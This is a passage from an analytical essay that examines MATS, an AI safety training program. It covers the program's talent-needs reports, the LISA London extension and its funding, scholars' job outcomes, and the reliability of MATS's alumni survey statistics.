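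Funders can reinforce this pattern. The established directions they preferred included those in Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals and the agendas of MATS's own mentors. Open Philanthropy's preferences therefore influenced which jobs existed, what independent researchers could get grants for and, through its funding of MATS, whom the field trained. The first commenter suspected that few young researchers asked for several years of funding to explore a new idea because they knew that nobody was offering such grants, which made it look as if there was nobody to fund.

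Kidd, who could also award grants through Manifund, responded by posting his own requests for proposals. He offered to consider funding exploratory PhDs or a revival of Refine, a program for developing new research agendas. But he doubted that long stipends would be enough for young researchers who lacked mentors and useful feedback. His concern is reasonable, though the shortage of mentors for unconventional work is probably partly due to the same lack of funding.

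MATS also learned little from the interviews about people who might start new organizations. One commenter said that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they needed was like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founding organizations. This is a serious gap because MATS says that most small organizations form around one Connector's ideas, so a Connector whom nobody wants to hire might still do a lot of good as a founder.

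Kidd later argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that higher status and pay were drawing potential founders and Amplifiers into research roles. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, having founded an organization himself. His list of successful founders includes Shlegeris, whom the 2024 report classified as a Connector, and Hendrycks, whom it classified as an Iterator, so not all founders are Connectors.

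### Managers, Iterators and the meaning of the rankings

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for scaling labs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published a month before the MATS report, the team had called managers the most important role it was hiring for. The commenter added that research engineers were also more important than the report suggested. This exception was substantial because the team employed 17 people and estimated that only about 50 full-time mechanistic interpretability positions existed worldwide.

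One of the report's authors replied that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a lab might value its next manager most and still need many more Iterators than managers. The author estimated that a manager could be worth as much as 2.5 to 5 employees, but noted that many organizations promote managers from within. The author also saw research engineers as broadly a kind of Iterator.

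This reply is convincing, but it shows that the rankings are ambiguous. They could mean how many people of each type an organization wants or how much it would value one more. MATS needs to know the numbers when it chooses a cohort, but the value of one more hire is more useful to someone choosing a career. The author estimates that a good manager would be worth more than an Iterator wherever a shortage of managers was limiting hiring. A team's size may also matter more than whether it belongs to a lab. Anthropic's team had 17 people, which is in the size range where MATS found that independent organizations preferred Amplifiers.

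Another commenter expected diminishing returns from adding more Iterators to the same research directions. The author replied that many interviewees had asked for about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money. But the author agreed that variety mattered, and thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would accomplish more than 30 Iterators. The author meant the advice to apply for "at least a few months," not permanently. These rough numbers are more informative than the published rankings, which don't show how many people each organization wanted.

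Readers cannot check how well the interviews support the rankings. The authors do not say how many interviews they held for each kind of organization, what questions they asked or how they combined the answers. Anonymity may have encouraged people to speak frankly, but it kept the authors from discussing Anthropic's case in detail. The 31 interviews covered several kinds of employers as well as funders and policy experts, so some of the rankings may depend on only a handful of people.

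### What had changed by late 2025

MATS did a similar study in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The results, published as *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, also cover governance, though fewer of the interviews were about it. Teichman describes the study as a synthesis of impressions and did not formally assess how well the 2024 findings had held up.

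Technical organizations still strongly preferred Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance and policy. But the shortage of senior people now seemed much more serious. In 2024, MATS had found that mainly mid-sized organizations needed more leaders. Teichman found that technical organizations in general lacked people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors well, so even organizations with money to spare tended to hire people who could work independently from the start. Some larger organizations could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

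This finding supports MATS's original premise that mentors' time is scarce. It also complicates the 2024 decision to favor Iterators, because a new Iterator who needs close supervision adds to the workload of the people in shortest supply.

Employers trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a researcher they knew, more than publications or interviews. Teichman concludes that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring, which favors MATS but follows fairly naturally from what employers said. Some interviewees thought that three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research.

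AI tools were also changing what employers wanted. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as they moved toward AI agents that could build entire software features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could recognize and correct badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. AI agents have improved a lot since the interviews, so this could happen sooner.

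Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Teichman commented that labs still wanted Iterators but were increasingly looking for a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. In 2024, interviewees had disagreed about future needs. However, the term "Connector" then meant someone who linked theory and experiment, while Teichman used it for people who create entirely new research paradigms. Some of the people employers now hoped to find might have counted as experienced Iterators in 2024.

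MATS had meanwhile moved further toward Iterators. In the comments on his 2025 essay, Kidd wrote that MATS placed people "predominantly as 'Iterators'" and that the share of strong Connectors in its cohorts seemed to have fallen, although their number had generally grown. He thought critics were seeing the effects of a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and research. One critic believed the quality of the typical scholar had declined, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, saying mentors' ratings, job placements and programming scores had all improved. The critic replied that these measures might mostly reflect skill in machine learning. Neither presented ratings of scholars' research taste, which Teichman's interviewees found the hardest quality to develop.

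## What happened to scholars afterwards, in London and in their careers?

Ten weeks was seldom long enough to finish a research project. Most of the winter scholars who joined the extension felt that they had only begun to build momentum in Berkeley and were still far from publishable results. The extension let them continue their work, mainly at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023 to house individual researchers and small safety organizations.

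### LISA and the case for London

LISA and MATS had close ties from the start. When Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced the new center, they listed Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith of MATS among its six team members. The advisory board included Henry Sleight, also on MATS's staff; Jessica Rumbelow, a mentor in the winter program; and Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who runs the safety organization Apollo Research. Apollo, Leap Labs, BlueDot Impact and various independent and university researchers worked from LISA, and several other training programs also used the office.

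LISA's founders thought the field lost people after they finished their training. Fox and colleagues wrote that many strong scholars struggled to find safety jobs at the end of MATS because there were few openings. People who carried on alone were less productive and had to do legal and administrative work that an organization would normally handle. LISA hoped to give them colleagues, practical help and eventually research fellowships.

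London suited the extension partly because of visas. According to MATS, foreign researchers can get permission to do independent research in Britain for up to six months, whereas the United States typically limits visits to three, and scholars would have already spent ten weeks in Berkeley. London was also more convenient for scholars whose mentors were in or near British time zones. Fox and colleagues add that it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI labs had offices, and that the British government had set up its AI Safety Institute there.

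Open Philanthropy funded LISA as well as MATS. It recommended £640,000 (about $821,000) over two years for the coworking space and made three other grants for general support. One was for $237,000, according to Open Philanthropy, and another, which followed an award in November 2023, was for £563,600 (about $739,000). The largest, for £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million), dates from March 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). The four grants total about $3.4 million. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay for the main program, some scholars' research during the extension, and the office where many of them did that research.

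### The spring 2024 extension

MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied for the spring extension, up from 26 participants in the previous one. It considered whether their mentors endorsed them, how good their research plans were, and whether they had found outside funding. Most mentors were keen for their scholars to continue. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors' support for funding a scholar's further research averaged 8.1 on a scale where 10 meant very strong support. Most scholars who had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund had won a grant.

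Because of these requirements, the 36 had already impressed a mentor and usually a grantmaker, so they should have done better on average than the 63 people who took part in the winter program.

MATS's two accounts differ on where scholars worked. In May 2024, Rocket and colleagues reported that 56% (20 people) worked at LISA. In its later retrospective, MATS reported that 45% (16 people) worked there, another 16 worked remotely, and four worked at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley. The earlier figure may describe where scholars planned to work. MATS also says in the retrospective that 17% of scholars in London signed up for LISA but spent little or no time there, which would explain most of the difference. Scholars mainly gave visas and personal reasons for working remotely.

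The extension had very little formal structure. Scholars saw their mentors less often than in Berkeley and planned much of their work around conference deadlines, especially the May deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Research managers became more important as mentors stepped back, and MATS assigned two full-time staff members to research management. The London scholars visited Google DeepMind, where they could discuss their projects with safety researchers.

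Scholars liked having uninterrupted time, and Sara Price called the extension "actually the most valuable part of MATS." Everyone worked full-time and nobody dropped out, but some scholars felt isolated. Scholars were evenly split between falling short of their output goals, meeting them and exceeding them. In one case, new scholars were extending the research of a former scholar they didn't know. MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

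About 75% of the extension scholars published something, but it is less clear how many had a peer-reviewed paper. In the summary of its retrospective, MATS says that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all the scholars. In the body, it says that about 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. MATS doesn't say how many scholars it had publication data for, so we can't tell which figure is right. Even the lower one would be a good result, given that most of the scholars had begun their projects that winter.

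### Jobs after the extension

The evidence on jobs comes from two small groups. Sixteen scholars, mostly from the London office, described their career plans near the end of the extension. Eighteen, half of the cohort, answered a follow-up survey or gave an interview about five months after it ended. (MATS says "three months" at one point, but the data date from early December 2024 and the extension ended in July.)

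Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety work, and three (17%) were unemployed. MATS also broke the group down by occupation:

| Situation in December 2024 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Job at an existing organization | 6% or about 17% | 1 or 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
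| Unemployed | 17% | 3 |

The retrospective's summary and body also disagree on how many scholars had jobs at existing organizations. The summary gives 6% (one scholar) at "technical safety orgs," while the body gives about 17% (three scholars) at "established orgs." Another scholar had co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research. Including that person, the total is 18 with the higher figure but only 16 with the lower one, so three seems more likely. The three may not all have been at safety organizations, though, which would explain the summary's lower figure.

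Most scholars wanted to work at a frontier lab and several tried to join one, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and succeeded. One person got a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab, and at least one who had hoped to join a lab was unemployed.

This result is disappointing, especially since mentors had thought many of the winter scholars could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. It suggests that a mentor's confidence was a poor guide to what would happen soon after the program. The mentors may still have been right, because half of the extension scholars did not take part in the follow-up, and five months is a short time to get such a competitive job. Scholars worried about the gap between their experience and what employers wanted. Some mentioned that top labs asked for three to five years of engineering work, which a few months of research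 could not replace.

MATS called the unemployment "a partial failure of our offboarding processes." It counted any paid position as employment, including a job outside AI safety or a place on another program, so the three people had no paid position of any kind. With 18 scholars missing from the data, the true rate could have been as low as 8% or much higher than 17%. MATS blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and in some cases insufficient technical skill. It planned to offer more career coaching and to identify at-risk scholars earlier, such as those with visa problems.

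Some scholars doing independent research were still looking for permanent jobs. Counting them as working on AI safety is fair, but it makes their transition into the field look more complete than it was.

MATS has nevertheless expanded the extension. In its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS reported that 75 of the 98 participants in its latest program were continuing into the extension, compared with 36 of 63 after the winter 2023–24 program.

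### The survey of earlier alumni

The main 2024 source on scholars' longer-term careers is the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which MATS published that September. It covers people who took part between the trial round and Summer 2023, so it excludes the 2024 cohorts. Seventy-two alumni, 46% of those eligible, answered its survey in roughly the first half of 2024, when the most recent had been out of the main program for less than a year and the earliest for about two years.

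Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78% doing alignment work. The rest included a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. About half said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize, and 8% said it had contributed nothing to their progress. When asked what would be useful at their current stage, 46% chose introductions to research collaborators and 39% chose job recommendations.

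The low response rate makes the share of alumni doing alignment work very uncertain. Of the roughly 157 alumni of the first four programs, 56 told MATS they were doing such work, and about 85 didn't answer. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those 85 were doing alignment work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

Neither extreme is plausible, but the true figure could easily be some way below 78%. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to fill in a survey from MATS, and those who felt they had failed might have preferred not to respond. But busy people with good jobs also ignore surveys. If half of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, the overall share would be about 63%.

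### The correction on capabilities work

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. It later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person out of 72.

The original figure came from five people. Two of them had not completed the program before Winter 2023–24, so they should not have been in the survey. Two others were eligible but first answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. Including those two would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS argues that this would be misleading because it had left out several other late respondents.

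That is a reasonable way to handle late answers, and MATS was open about the change. But the 1.4% is only slightly reassuring, because more than half of alumni did not respond. MATS also published how the three eligible people described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model, and another worked on both alignment and pretraining there. The third was at an incubator for startups meant to improve AI safety. The figure therefore depends heavily on which categories people chose for their work. Most alumni on labs' safety teams chose alignment, but some chose capabilities as well.

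### Would it have happened anyway?

Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. The most common kind was a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers; 45% had written one. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program.

This figure combines "possibly" and "probably", which mean very different things. Almost any paper "possibly" would not have happened if its author had spent the previous summer elsewhere. MATS does not give separate figures in its text, so the share who answered "probably" could be much smaller. Among the other answers, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said one to six months, and 8% said it had made the quality much higher.

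Alumni can't observe what they would have done without MATS, so they have to guess. People who enjoyed a program and built a career on it may give it too much credit or underestimate their other opportunities. MATS selects people who are already capable and interested in alignment, and some of the winter scholars had expected to do alignment research without it. Many such people would have published something, though perhaps not the same paper.

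Individual answers are also hard to interpret. One respondent had organized two conferences on alignment and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how models learn. They said that probably neither would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up both by less than six months and by more than six months. The answers may have applied to different conferences, but the survey format couldn't show this.

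One respondent wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS." Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, explains in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let Apollo's future founders watch each other work before they committed to anything. This specific account of how MATS made the difference makes the claim more convincing, though Hobbhahn cannot know whether the same people would have met some other way.

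Other founders gave MATS varying amounts of credit. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought the organization would probably not exist without MATS. The respondent from Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training, found it "very hard to say" what would have happened without the program, but guessed that a similar research agenda would have appeared more than a year later. The caution makes this answer more credible, and speeding up a new line of research by a year could still be valuable.

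### Alumni who were less satisfied

MATS asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of the outcomes they reported. Many said no, but one called the experience slightly negative overall because it had made them feel that they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. This person wondered whether that might have been useful to realize, and didn't blame MATS alone.

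Most of the other complaints concerned what alumni had given up. A former machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, where the technical problems were harder. Another alum thought they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better. Others said the program's written proposal and short talk took time from research, or that leaving to work on something unrelated slightly affected their relationship with a PhD supervisor.

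When asked about career plans, one alumnus said they had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Not everyone who does independent research, as 29% of respondents did, prefers it to a job.

These are individual comments, and MATS does not say how common such views were. They are useful mainly because they describe downsides that counts of jobs and papers leave out. For example, someone who gives up a good engineering career for a series of short grants counts as a success in those statistics.

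### What later tracking adds

MATS said in its discussion of the 2024 survey that it was separately researching where every former participant worked, since this information was usually public. This should greatly reduce non-response. By autumn 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded active startups in the field.

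There are about 300 of these alumni, including both 2024 cohorts, so 80% would be roughly 240 people and 10% roughly 30. The 30 are co-founders, and several may have started the same organization, so there may be fewer than 30 organizations.

If the 80% also held for the people MATS had tried to survey in 2024, about 82% of non-respondents would have been working on safety, slightly more than among respondents. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that non-response had not inflated the survey's result much. The comparison is imperfect because the later figure covers more cohorts and a different date, and "AI safety/security" may be broader than alignment work. MATS's announcements also don't explain how it classified each job.

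MATS has presented these numbers in different ways. In its call for Summer 2026, it applied "about 80%" and "around 10%" to alumni in general, not just those who graduated before 2025. It restored that restriction when advertising its autumn 2026 program. MATS now says on its website that 75% of all alumni work in alignment, transparency and security. Recent alumni have had less time to find jobs, which could explain the lower figure even if the program works as well as before.

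Outside evidence is limited. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* studied more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, including MATS, and also found that about 80% had stayed in AI safety. But it covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to list it. Clay used AI tools and subjective judgment to classify the alumni, and describes the results as "directional rather than conclusional."

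*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, treats both sets of figures with caution. Its author thinks MATS may place people better than most fellowships because of its prestige, and doubts that much more than 80% of fellows across all programs stay in the field. The author also thinks the 2024 analysis points to a significant counterfactual impact. That seems too generous, since the evidence is alumni's own guesses. MATS's prestige also makes its effect harder to measure, because it attracts people who would have had good prospects without the program.

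A grantmaker on the team that funds MATS at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is more confident. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the grantmaker cites the team's surveys and many conversations as evidence that past programs of this kind had "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field. The surveys have the advantage of covering more than MATS alumni, but they come from an organization judging the kind of work it funds.

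The later figures also don't show how many alumni work at scaling labs, which was central to the dispute over the winter program. A reader asked MATS for that number in 2024, and MATS promised to publish more detailed employment data. In its 2025 announcement, MATS said that more than 200 alumni work at organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but that total also includes alumni at the British government's AI institute, independent evaluators and other nonprofits.
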